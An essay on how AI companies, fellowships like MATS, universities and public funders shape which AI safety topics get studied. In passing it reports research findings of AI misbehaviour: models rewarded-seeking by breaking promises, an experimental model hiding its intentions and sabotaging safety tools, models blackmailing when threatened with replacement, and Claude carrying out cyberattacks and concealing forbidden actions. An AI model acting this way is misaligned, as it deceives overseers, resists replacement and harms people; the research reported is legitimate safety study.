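For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), Lennart Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. He had a language model estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, then fitted a curve to each company's results over time. The safety share seemed to be rising at OpenAI and, slightly, at DeepMind. It was falling at Anthropic, which surprised him because people in AI safety generally rank Anthropic first. He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company dated mostly from 2023.

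Finke acknowledged that a DeepMind paper and a post on OpenAI's front page may represent very different amounts of work, and that the fall at Anthropic might only mean that its product teams had started writing more posts. Finke's method would count each of the nine most recent entries on OpenAI's publications page in December 2026 as one item, though they include a new model's release, advice for circuit board designers, a benchmark for everyday errands and an account of how the company monitors its agents for misalignment.

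When Finke posted *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* on a forum, a reader pointed out that he had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which has 37 entries for 2025 alone. Even if some also appeared on the main site, adding the rest could easily remove the decline. Another reader noted that DeepMind does a lot of scientific research unrelated to language models, which it can publish freely, making safety look like a smaller part of its work.

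The same reader's main objection, which applies to any count of this kind, was that companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, because competitors would use it. Suppose a company has 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects. If it publishes half of the safety projects and one in twenty of the capability projects, the public will see ten safety papers and four capability papers. Safety would make up 71% of the published research but only 20% of the actual research. Finke replied that he would expect successful capability research to appear after about six months, but the reader said that the leading companies hardly ever release it. Outsiders can't correct for this without knowing how much each company holds back, so the share of company papers about safety is close to useless as a measure of company priorities.

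Comparing safety agendas with one another is more feasible, but it has the same problem because companies publish some kinds of safety research more readily than others. They withhold details that would help attackers, and they have reason to keep safety research from competitors when it also improves products. Some researchers may also not bother to write up their work.

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that the group on Google DeepMind's safety team working on better human oversight spends most of its effort on experiments with debate, none of which had yet been published. This does not fit well with the expectation in 2024 that companies would neglect debate because it would take years to produce benefits. Most of the team's work on safeguards for dangerous capabilities is also unpublished, so a count of its papers would understate its interest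 in misuse.

A researcher who joined OpenAI's alignment team found more safety research going on than expected. In *Announcing*, a post about the company's new alignment blog, the researcher explained that much of this work had no suitable place to be published, often because it was too short or informal for the main blog. OpenAI's *Hello World* says the new blog is for work that otherwise "wouldn't have been published". Someone comparing the number of OpenAI's safety publications before and after the blog opened could therefore mistake a new place to publish for a new interest in safety.

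Companies also influence safety research they don't lead, which counts by first author miss. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counted safety papers at the three big machine learning conferences. Google DeepMind led 42 of them but had at least one author on 107. OpenAI had at least one author on 74, and Anthropic on 51. DeepMind's safety team also says it advised on more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. Some of the researchers it advised presumably chose subjects that a DeepMind adviser could help with.

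### The companies' own reasons

The companies' safety teams explain their priorities mostly by urgency and feasibility. Shah and colleagues, who set out Google DeepMind's approach in 2025, thought it plausible that very powerful AI would arrive by 2030. They therefore preferred safeguards that a company could quickly add to its current training methods. They accepted that more theoretical approaches might offer stronger guarantees, but doubted that these would be ready in time. They also expected AI to improve without sudden jumps, so researchers could test their methods on each generation of models and leave the problems of far more powerful systems until later. Given these assumptions, it makes sense to devote few resources to safety by design, whatever its commercial value.

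By July 2026 the team had moved closer to the company's products. Shah and Farquhar write that it used to avoid working on the immediate problems of Gemini, Google's main model, because such work took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. The team now thinks that progress on current models carries over to the models that will soon speed up AI research, because the two are similar enough. It looks for projects likely to have lasting value, then works with the Gemini teams to apply the results. It complains that alignment evaluation projects are usually important or manageable, but seldom both.

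Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes the purpose of the company's alignment team as preventing catastrophes, such as mass loss of life or a permanent loss of human control. It says a central challenge is finding concrete technical work that people can do on these risks now. A team with that purpose will naturally leave medical errors and copyright to others, so the absence of these subjects from its blog reflects a division of labour inside the company as well as any view about their importance. The company still decides how many people to assign to each kind of work.

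These reasons may be sincere, but nearly all of them also suit a company's commercial interests. A safeguard that fits the existing training process is cheaper than a new kind of AI, and a model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell. Readers can't tell from the team's statements which consideration came first. DeepMind's shift on interpretability is slightly better evidence that research results influence what a company studies. Its researchers had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into pieces that people might recognise. They tried the tool on several practical tasks, published mostly negative results, and moved most of their effort to other work.

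Access to frontier models also influences what the companies choose to study. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether training teaches a model to please whatever grades its answers, even against its developer's wishes. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that had not included safety training, and trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

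In the next experiment, the models could keep a promise to a supervisor only by failing to finish a task. A version of o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learnt that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learnt that the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty depended much more on what it had learnt about the grader. Only OpenAI had these saved versions, so nobody could have done this experiment without its cooperation.

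Anthropic has used its own training materials in a similar way. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the company trained an experimental model on real coding exercises from the development of Claude. The model began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either. An outsider could build imitation exercises, but would have to argue that they resembled the real ones.

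If companies should study what only they can study, it makes sense for them to run experiments on the training of frontier models, and much of their focus on work before release follows from that choice. Outsiders can sometimes get the access they need for such research. For example, Google DeepMind (2025) has agreed to share proprietary models and data with the UK AI Security Institute for joint research on topics such as monitoring a model's reasoning.

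But the same argument should lead companies to study harm after release, since they alone have full records of how people use their products. They have published much less of that research, and they published the smaller share of papers on misinformation and medicine. Privacy accounts for some of the difference, because research on product use involves customers' conversations that need protecting, and research on training runs does not. Liability probably accounts for some of it too, and the commercial explanation is stronger here than in the comparison with universities.

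## How do jobs and fellowships steer researchers?

The equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, roughly double the number in 2022. Another 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 100. In both figures, two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one. The estimates come from a headcount of organisations in the field. Its compiler used an AI research tool to find many of them, then estimated each one's staff from its website.

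The headcount lists 70 technical organisations and puts each in a single category. Without the three that had closed, they add up as follows.

| Category | FTEs | Largest employer |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 210 | Apart Research (40) |
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic (40) |
| Evaluations | 100 | UK AI Security Institute (50) |
| Language model safety | 82 | OpenAI (15) |
| Reinforcement learning safety | 29 | David Krueger's group (15) |
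| AI security | 21 | Palisade Research and Realm Labs (6 each) |
| Control | 11 | Redwood Research (10) |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | Vincent Conitzer's group (8) |
| Interdisciplinary work | 10 | PIBBSS and ACS (5 each) |
| Agent foundations | 8 | Dovetail Research (5) |
| Seven smaller categories | 20 | Epoch AI (5) |

The rows add up to 624, slightly more than the compiler's own total, and Apart Research is listed twice. Though the numbers are rough, some subjects clearly depend heavily on one employer. A single government institute employed half of the people working on evaluations. Eight of the 11 people working on multi-agent alignment were in Conitzer's group, whose laboratory Macroscopic had promised to help set up. The list has no category for digital minds.

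The categories don't reliably show what individual researchers work on. For example, the headcount lists all 40 of Anthropic's researchers under interpretability, although the company also has teams for alignment and for stress-testing its models.

### Who counts as a safety researcher?

By this count, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together employed only 90 of the field's researchers, or about one in seven.

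The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, by contrast, estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff "in some sense" work on iterative alignment alone. Iterative alignment means repeatedly adjusting a model so that it gives better answers, and most of these people belong to the post-training teams that turn a raw model into a usable product. If those 500 replaced the headcount's 90 company researchers, the companies' share of the field would rise from one in seven to about half.

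The two estimates differ mainly because they use different definitions of safety research. A company would need its post-training staff even if nobody feared a catastrophe. If those staff count as safety researchers, product plans determine what a large part of the field works on. Otherwise, most safety researchers work at places that depend on philanthropists, governments and universities.

Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of the training programme MATS, defines the field differently and has put it at 2,000 to 4,000 FTEs. A university researcher objected that the compiler's headcount covers people at AI safety organisations and misses those who study safety elsewhere without using the label. The compiler agreed. A staff member at one of the listed policy centres pointed out that the headcount also overcounts, since perhaps only a quarter of that centre's 25 FTEs worked on the risks of very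 advanced AI.

### From fellowship to job

Many newcomers enter the field through a fellowship. MATS is one of the biggest, and *Apply to MATS 9.0* reported that it had trained more than 450 researchers in three and a half years. In summer 2026 it had places for 120 fellows with 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*, and about 2,200 people applied. Some mentors belonged to research groups at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic also runs its own programme, which started as a pilot for 10 to 15 people and has had more than 200 participants since early 2025.

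Employers rely on these programmes because they have too few senior researchers to supervise beginners. In 23 interviews in late 2025, hiring managers, research leads and funders said this shortage leads them to look for people who need little supervision. They give the most weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a recommendation from a colleague they trust. A fellow's choice of mentor can therefore affect both their first research project and their first job.

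Some MATS fellows credit the programme's contacts as much as its training. In MATS's survey of its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 32 respondents said the programme improved their research or technical skills, 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. Alumni chose whether to reply, so those who did well are probably over-represented.

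Most alumni seem to stay in the field. MATS says 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, including more than 200 at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic says over 35% of its past fellows joined the company full-time to work on safety. If that share applied to all 200 fellows, Anthropic would have gained about 70 safety researchers, more than the headcount gave for the whole company. The headcount was either too low or soon out of date.

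*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* found that most scholars had hoped to join a leading AI company, but it found no clear case of one who had done so within five months. A third were doing independent research instead, 22% were studying for a doctorate, and 17% had not found work.

A few fellows end up building AI rather than making it safer. An analyst who quickly reviewed 647 profiles from nine fellowships by eye estimated that around 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. That share may grow, because Anthropic's programme now covers more than safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks in reinforcement learning and machine learning system performance alongside safety and security.

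Company fellowships also pay more. Anthropic has advertised a stipend of $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, plus roughly $15,000 a month for computing. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* offered $5,000 a month and $8,000 for computing, though it also covered housing and meals. MATS has since raised its stipend to $6,400 a month for the winter 2027 cohort. The higher pay gives people a reason to prefer a company's fellowship. MATS pays the same stipend in every track, so the stipend doesn't reward one threat model over another. Its computing budgets, which are capped at $16,000 a month in technical tracks and $8,000 in the others, do make expensive experiments easier to take on.

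### Who chooses the project?

What a MATS fellow studies depends on decisions that start well before the fellow applies. *MATS mentor selection*, by Daniel Filan of MATS, describes how the programme chose mentors for winter 2024–25. Eighty-seven people offered to mentor a total of 223 scholars, but MATS expected to have only 80 places. Twelve advisers from research organisations, companies, think tanks and grantmakers rated the would-be mentors from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more. It also took some who averaged between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected that its advisers had biases.

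Most of the advisers focused on applicants in their own fields. Six of the 12 worked on control or red-teaming, six on interpretability, and two on cooperative AI.

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Scholars assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| AI agency, including cooperative AI | 15 | 6 | 10 |
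| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |

Interpretability attracted the most mentor applicants, but MATS accepted only 29% of them, compared with 61% in oversight and control. MATS's advisers may have thought less of the interpretability proposals, but MATS had also planned to change the balance. After an earlier cohort, it announced in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that it would move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and set up a board of advisers to help choose mentors. This is one of the clearer examples of steering in the field. If MATS had accepted mentors in proportion to the applications, about 11 mentors, instead of seven, would have worked on interpretability, and some scholars would presumably have studied something else.

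The change lasted into summer 2026, when MATS mentors took fellows in groups called streams. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* lists 13 experimental research streams on control and oversight, 11 on dangerous capabilities, eight on interpretability and two on security, with one stream counted under two headings. It leaves out Neel Nanda's interpretability stream, which selects its fellows separately. Interpretability was also slightly harder to get into. Its mentors shortlisted 6.8% of their applicants, compared with 9.4% in control and oversight.

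Once fellows arrive, mentors usually propose the projects. In the stream run by Anthropic's researchers, according to MATS, mentors present their ideas in an opening session, and fellows spend about a week trying some before listing their preferences. Whoever proposed a project becomes its main mentor and has the most say over important decisions. Fellows can also propose their own projects. Elsewhere in MATS, one pair of mentors sets the general direction for their fellows, and another stream puts all its fellows on the same project.

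Anthropic's fellows choose and shape projects that mentors have suggested, and the research has to fit the company's priorities. Much of it concerns misalignment. In one project, fellows put 16 leading models in simulated companies, and some of the models resorted to blackmail when threatened with replacement. In another, a model given a preference for owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists picked up the preference. Misaligned behaviour could spread the same way.

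A project can also extend a mentor's existing work. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the J-lens, Anthropic's method for finding which concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. Kola Ayonrinde led the project as an Anthropic fellow, and Jack Lindsey works on the team that invented the method. An outsider might never have thought of the project and would have had less help with it.

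Ana could propose her study of collusion to the mentors in Anthropic's stream. If none of them wanted to supervise it, she could look for another stream or accept a project on the company's list. One stream at MATS is fairly close to her subject: it runs leading AI agents together for long periods to see how they behave.

Fellowships can also broaden the field. MATS has a stream on secret loyalties, where a model covertly serves one person's interests, a concern closely related to concentration of power. MATS also added a biosecurity track in autumn 2026. Anthropic's mentors offer model welfare among other subjects, and Good Ventures refused to fund work on model welfare until October 2025.

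It is still unclear how much fellowships change what people study. MATS expects applicants to its largest track to be able to explain how their research would reduce the risks from advanced AI, so many of them presumably arrive with firm views. Kidd has discussed admitting some applicants at random to measure the programme's impact. Such a trial could also track what the accepted and rejected applicants were studying a few years later. Any consistent difference in what the two groups studied would be steering, since only chance would have decided who was admitted.

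### Papers by fellows and their mentors

In the three-conference count, MATS was the lead organisation on the most safety papers, with 48, followed by the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The companies are far ahead when papers are counted by any affiliation, with 107 for DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic.

The rules behind the first ranking favour fellowships. The compilers credited a fellowship programme with a paper even if the authors only thanked it in the acknowledgements, but credited a company only when its own staff led the work. A MATS fellow's paper co-written with an Anthropic mentor would therefore count for MATS in the first ranking and for Anthropic in the second. Mila's total is also probably too high, because the classifier sometimes credited it with papers that its members had only co-written or mentored.

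Neither ranking shows who chose the subject. In a stream where mentors propose the projects, the company researcher listed last on the paper may well have chosen it, even if the company paid for only part of the work.

### When an employer changes direction

OpenAI formed its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other groups. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety.

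OpenAI continued to study misalignment after dissolving its Superalignment team. The Shallow review lists several safety teams there in 2025, including one for alignment, but it found no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda. Leike moved to Anthropic, which now quotes him in its advertisement for fellows. Research also continued on one of the team's subjects, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, though the review lists only four outputs on it for 2025. The dissolution seems to have moved people between employers and somewhat slowed work on that subject. Nobody can say how much work the team would have done with the computing power it was promised.

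Interpretability research changed direction without anyone closing a team. For years, its most ambitious researchers tried to explain a model's calculations piece by piece. In December 2025, Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had largely given this up. The team would instead use whatever methods helped with specific safety problems and measure its progress on tasks that researchers could test now. Nanda and his colleagues urged other researchers in companies and universities to do the same.

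Nanda's reasons were mostly scientific. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reported that Nanda thought the most ambitious form of the research was probably dead, because he saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. The team's disappointing results with sparse autoencoders had supported that view. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda also cited the influence of research by a rival company, Anthropic, on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell when people were testing it.

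Anthropic's own interpretability team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team was now concentrating on research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. Most of his reasons concerned the company's own models. Claude Mythos 5.2 had become much better at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model wrote was becoming less reliable for catching bad behaviour. Claude had also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The company needed someone to investigate what the model had been "thinking", and the team had the tools to do it.

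Anthropic's needs as an employer clearly steered its research. A university laboratory with the same skills would not have had to explain Claude's cyberattacks to the public. These needs changed the two teams' methods and timing, but both teams were studying misalignment before and still are. Slower attempts to understand how models work get less attention as a result.

Several critics think that is a serious loss. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to justify their theories before inventing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that once researchers have to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, only work that scores well survives, whether or not it explains anything.

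The older research continues. In the year before DeepMind's announcement, the Shallow review counted 33 outputs on reverse-engineering models and 44 on sparse coding, the approach that includes sparse autoencoders. It listed only three on pragmatic interpretability, although it estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people were working on it full-time. The start-up Goodfire still argues that individual neurons in language models are easier to interpret than people had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that when Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Researchers outside the big companies can't check whether this also holds for the companies' secret designs.

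DeepMind's change may still influence people outside the company, since Nanda trains fellows at MATS and has advised it on choosing mentors. But MATS decided to reduce its emphasis on interpretability well before December 2025, so DeepMind's change can't have caused that decision.

### What company jobs offer

People who defend working at an AI company usually say that researchers there get better models, more computing power and a chance to change the products. There is good evidence for the last of these. An early Anthropic fellow helped develop a method that blocks whole classes of jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards) using only a few examples. The method became a key part of the protections on Anthropic's more dangerous models. Lindsey's team has developed tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic now uses them to monitor its products, though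 he doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

Some of this work can only be done inside the company, because only the company can test whether a safety method works in a real product without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. However, the hiring managers interviewed in 2025 said companies mostly give these jobs to engineers they already employ. A fellowship is more likely to lead to research than to a place on the team that puts the results into a product.

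Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025 after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a team at Open Philanthropy that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how it could cause a catastrophe. He wrote about power-seeking and scheming, while colleagues worked on AI takeover and on coups carried out with AI. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest grantmaker, was therefore paying its own staff to develop threat models as well as funding outsiders to study them. At Anthropic, Carlsmith's job was to help design Claude's character, so his work shifted from explaining the dangers of AI to shaping a product.

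Before publishing the article announcing his move, he showed it to the communications staff of both organisations, but he made clear that he spoke only for himself. There is no sign that either organisation asked for changes. Still, a researcher who expects an employer to read a draft may avoid some criticisms without being told to, and outsiders would not know.

Working at an AI company also gives researchers more influence over some threats than others. A researcher who finds a new jailbreak can help Anthropic block it, and one who detects scheming can help retrain the model. Nobody can fix gradual disempowerment by changing Claude, because it would result from decisions by thousands of firms and governments. Researchers who want their work used therefore have a good reason to join a company and study misuse or misalignment, even if they think other dangers are just as serious.

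## What do universities and public funders reward?

University researchers have more freedom than company staff to choose a subject, but they have to turn it into publications. A doctoral student has a few years to produce several papers, usually on a small computing budget, and the big machine learning conferences reject most submissions. The safest choice is a question that one or two people can answer within months and that reviewers can judge quickly. Hiring committees later look at how often other researchers have cited the resulting papers.

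Suppose Ana starts a doctorate, finds no supervisor for her project on collusion, and considers adversarial robustness and gradual disempowerment instead.

For adversarial robustness, she can download a standard set of labelled photographs and an image classifier that other people have already tested. She decides how much an attacker may change each photograph, usually so little that a person wouldn't notice. She then runs the strongest attacks she can find and calculates a score:

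robust accuracy = photographs the model still labels correctly under attack ÷ all photographs tested

Suppose the best published defence correctly classifies 6,000 of 10,000 photographs and a student's new defence correctly classifies 6,300. She has raised the score from 60% to 63%, and reviewers can compare the two numbers in one table. She needs a few graphics processors, but no participants, partners or ethics approval. If another student breaks her defence the following year, that student publishes a paper too and has to cite hers.

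To study disempowerment, Ana would first have to decide what counts as losing influence. She might ask whether town councils that rely on AI advice become less able to make decisions without it. She would have no standard dataset and no earlier score to beat. She would need councils willing to take part, similar councils that don't use AI, ethics approval, and enough time for a change to appear. The company behind the AI might replace the model halfway through the study. If she found no difference after two years, the advice might be harmless or she might have measured the wrong thing. Reviewers at a machine learning conference might also suggest that she submit the paper to a political science journal instead.

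She could make this project more like the first by having language models play the councillors. That might take her a month, but she would learn how models act in a simulation and very little about real councils. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has noticed a similar tendency in alignment research. The team says people struggle to tell which problems are most critical, so they concentrate on ones that are "theoretically appealing or empirically tractable".

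Researchers also work on problems where progress is hard to score. Interpretability has more than twice as many papers as adversarial robustness at the three big conferences, although researchers still disagree about what makes a good explanation of a model. Much of this work is cheap, though, because a student can study the internals of a small open model on a modest budget.

### Research on people

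*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) examines why AI safety and ethics researchers so rarely collect evidence from people. It draws on a survey of 93 researchers and interviews with 17, recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two fields together. Respondents in all three areas covered, technical, social and governance research, did fewer interviews, experiments and field studies than they thought would be valuable.

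Survey respondents rated how much various barriers had affected them, from 0 to 4. Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8. Harm to their careers and to their publications each averaged only about 1, which doesn't fit well with the idea that academic rewards put people off.

But these rewards may influence researchers' choices partly because some studies take longer than others. One interviewee described a colleague who ran large human studies and wanted to return to benchmarks, which could produce a good result in a few months. Researchers who had never considered a human study would also have no reason to report that publication pressure had kept them from doing one.

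Studying how people interact with AI can cost far more than computational research. One interviewee lost a major grant and had to drop a study of this kind, which had an estimated cost of $300,000. Another put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000. That figure probably leaves out salaries, so the true difference is smaller, but a student without a grant could still afford only the computational paper.

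Supervisors and colleagues also influence what researchers study. One student's adviser wanted to improve benchmark scores and reach human-level AI, so the student planned to "shoehorn in" more important questions while making the doctorate look like ordinary AI research. Another interviewee's mentors opposed studies of people. A woman in a theoretical group avoided such studies because she feared that colleagues would stop taking her seriously as a theorist.

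These interviews are better evidence of what obstructs willing researchers than of how many are willing, because the interviewees volunteered and Bo and colleagues all do human research themselves. Their survey also found that technical researchers favoured human methods less than social researchers did, and that the preference for such methods was weaker for future risks. Both patterns could discourage human studies of gradual disempowerment, since it unfolds slowly and technical researchers dominate the field.

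Universities are hard to replace for research on people, because non-profits and companies often have no ethics board to approve it. A policy manager at one non-profit deals with this by paying for students' fellowships at universities.

### Growth outside the safety organisations

Academic incentives now affect a larger part of the field. In the three-conference count, 16% of safety papers in 2026 had a known connection to a safety organisation or funder. Papers without a known connection rose from four in 2019 to 804 in 2026, accounting for about 85% of the growth in safety papers over that period.

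The search missed some connections, but even if it found only half the connections in 2026, more than two-thirds of the papers would still have none. So a few donors can't be setting the agenda at these conferences simply by paying for the research.

Donors could still have made some subjects respectable for other researchers to take up. The most likely examples are dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, and scheming and deception, newer subjects that dedicated safety organisations studied early. Together these have 142 papers, or 6% of the total. Even if donors' influence explains all of those papers, most of what newcomers study still needs another explanation.

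Many researchers were already studying adversarial robustness and interpretability in 2019. Much of the other safety research concerns chatbots. The number of safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, soon after ChatGPT gave thousands of machine learning researchers a new kind of system to test. Alignment training has mixed origins, because company safety teams helped develop its best-known technique before every chatbot maker needed it.

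Open Philanthropy helped bring academics in more directly through the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main public funder of American computer science. According to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, the NSF announced its 2023 call for proposals after a year of negotiation, and Open Philanthropy's support was "essential to creating this opportunity". Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, a quarter of the planned total. Computer scientists who had never heard of Open Philanthropy could now win a safety grant that any American university would recognise. The NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards.

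Citations could show how much influence donors had. If newcomers to a subject mostly cite donor-funded research, donors probably helped establish it as a research area, but their role was smaller if newcomers mostly cite company papers or older academic work.

### How funders write their calls

Public funders can reach people whom a small circle of donors would never meet, but who applies depends on how the funders word their calls for proposals. Bo and colleagues argue that calls for technical topics discourage researchers from proposing studies of people.

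*Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), an NSF call for proposals, required applicants to define safety precisely and show, by mathematics or experiment, how far their system achieved it. The NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked a section on this. The call listed "competently achieving unintended objectives", which describes misalignment, among the dangers. It excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, including much of the work on misuse. This gave academics a reason to leave that subject, one of the easiest to publish on. But the call can't explain why interpretability overtook adversarial robustness in 2023, because its first deadline was in May of that year.

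The funding-listings website Granted reported in 2026 that the NSF was planning a new forum for university research with two other American agencies. The forum would offer $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to a year. A year is long enough to produce a paper or two on robustness, but not to complete Ana's study of councils.

UK AISI openly tried to steer research through the Alignment Project. It planned to break alignment into well-defined problems within existing fields, find experts who weren't working on alignment, and pay them to solve the problems. It therefore sorted its questions by academic discipline, and it told applicants that it had chosen areas it thought the safety community "currently underrates". For example, UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes work for theorists on when a weaker supervisor can reliably oversee a stronger AI system.

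UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems and look like the outside experts UK AISI was hoping to attract. Another went to LawZero, a non-profit that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had founded. LawZero was already developing what it calls a safe-by-design system, so that grant looks more like support for work that would have happened anyway. Tracking the 41 shortlisted teams that received nothing would help show how much the programme changed what researchers study. If most of them went on to study alignment anyway, the programme did more to select researchers who were already heading into the field than to bring in new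 ones.

A researcher can also describe old work in new terms to fit a new call for proposals. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford won a grant to test a training method that Silverstein had helped develop, and to find out whether it makes models easier to steer towards safety. The grant may have redirected their research or paid for the next step of a project they would have pursued anyway, described differently.

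The Alignment Project broadened the methods and disciplines used to study misalignment, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limits it to risks from misaligned systems, which leaves out other threat models. Reviewers scored proposals on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and grantees had to report on milestones to receive their monthly payments. An economist with an interesting but undeveloped concern would have struggled to meet these terms.

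AI companies helped to pay for the UK's AI alignment project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also backed it. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that took part. An OpenAI board member, Zico Kolter, sat on the advisory board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

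Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects won. But the guidance, which UK AISI wrote before OpenAI joined, let each funder score applications by its own criteria. None of this shows that a company changed a decision. More likely, companies had an influence because they were more willing to add money to a programme on misalignment, which they already study, than to one on the harm their products do after release.

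UK AISI first expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but its *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year. UK AISI still expects to offer other academic grants. If those grants don't cover the same subjects, some of the researchers it recruited from other fields may return to those fields when the money runs out.

Britain's ARIA has committed more. Its *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million programme that originally aimed to build AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees, an approach close to safety by design, which companies mostly neglect. ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop the programme's machine learning, then cancelled that part in late 2025.

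In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple writes that AI companies had advanced faster than he expected, and he thought their models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund. He told two colleagues that he would probably choose no winner. One of them suggested stopping immediately, and ARIA's chief executive agreed. The £18 million went to mathematical tools instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* adds that international agreement on the original scheme had become less likely.

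Dalrymple had been preparing for AI systems that people could not trust. ARIA still funds work on formal proof, but it now asks teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs of its security, and much of this work is meant to protect power grids and water systems from attackers who use AI. A few people at one agency thus moved a large sum from research on misalignment towards research on misuse, in response to events rather than to pressure from a donor.

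ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) sets out the agency's other large programme, a £49.8 million plan for tools that let agents deal securely with one another on their users' behalf. Teams will enter agents in a regular contest with a public leaderboard and an initial prize pool of £8 million. Agents will score points for completing their tasks and for obeying security rules, such as a ban on leaking data.

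The contest would give multi-agent research the kind of score that helps people publish on robustness, but it could leave out Ana's subject. If two shops' agents agreed to keep prices high, completed their tasks and leaked nothing, they would do well unless the organisers had written a rule to protect customers.

Ana would have a better chance with Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy. In *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the foundation asks how to detect and prevent collusion between agents in realistic settings. It also wants ways to preserve human agency, citing research on gradual disempowerment, and suggests measuring agency by how much better people do with an AI system's help. That measure would cover only part of the problem, because a person might do better with AI every year and still lose influence.

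In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for ambitious ones. It warned that proposals for new benchmarks would be uncompetitive without a convincing argument that the tests measured what they were meant to. This should discourage some of the quick benchmark papers that conferences accept. But the foundation also marked down plans merely to "explore" a question, which is often how work on an unfamiliar risk begins. In a separate pilot, the foundation chose both the threat model and the method, offering $300,000 to $1 million for interpretability methods that detect deceptive behaviour (*Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*).

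Britain has also paid for research on structural risk, but much less. UK AISI's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* explains that the institute had so far focused on models, while many dangers depend on the systems and infrastructure around them. The institute made 20 awards, according to *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026). The UK government also announced a £5 million Challenge Fund for problems such as misuse and the protection of critical systems.

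| Programme | Total | Size of grants | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
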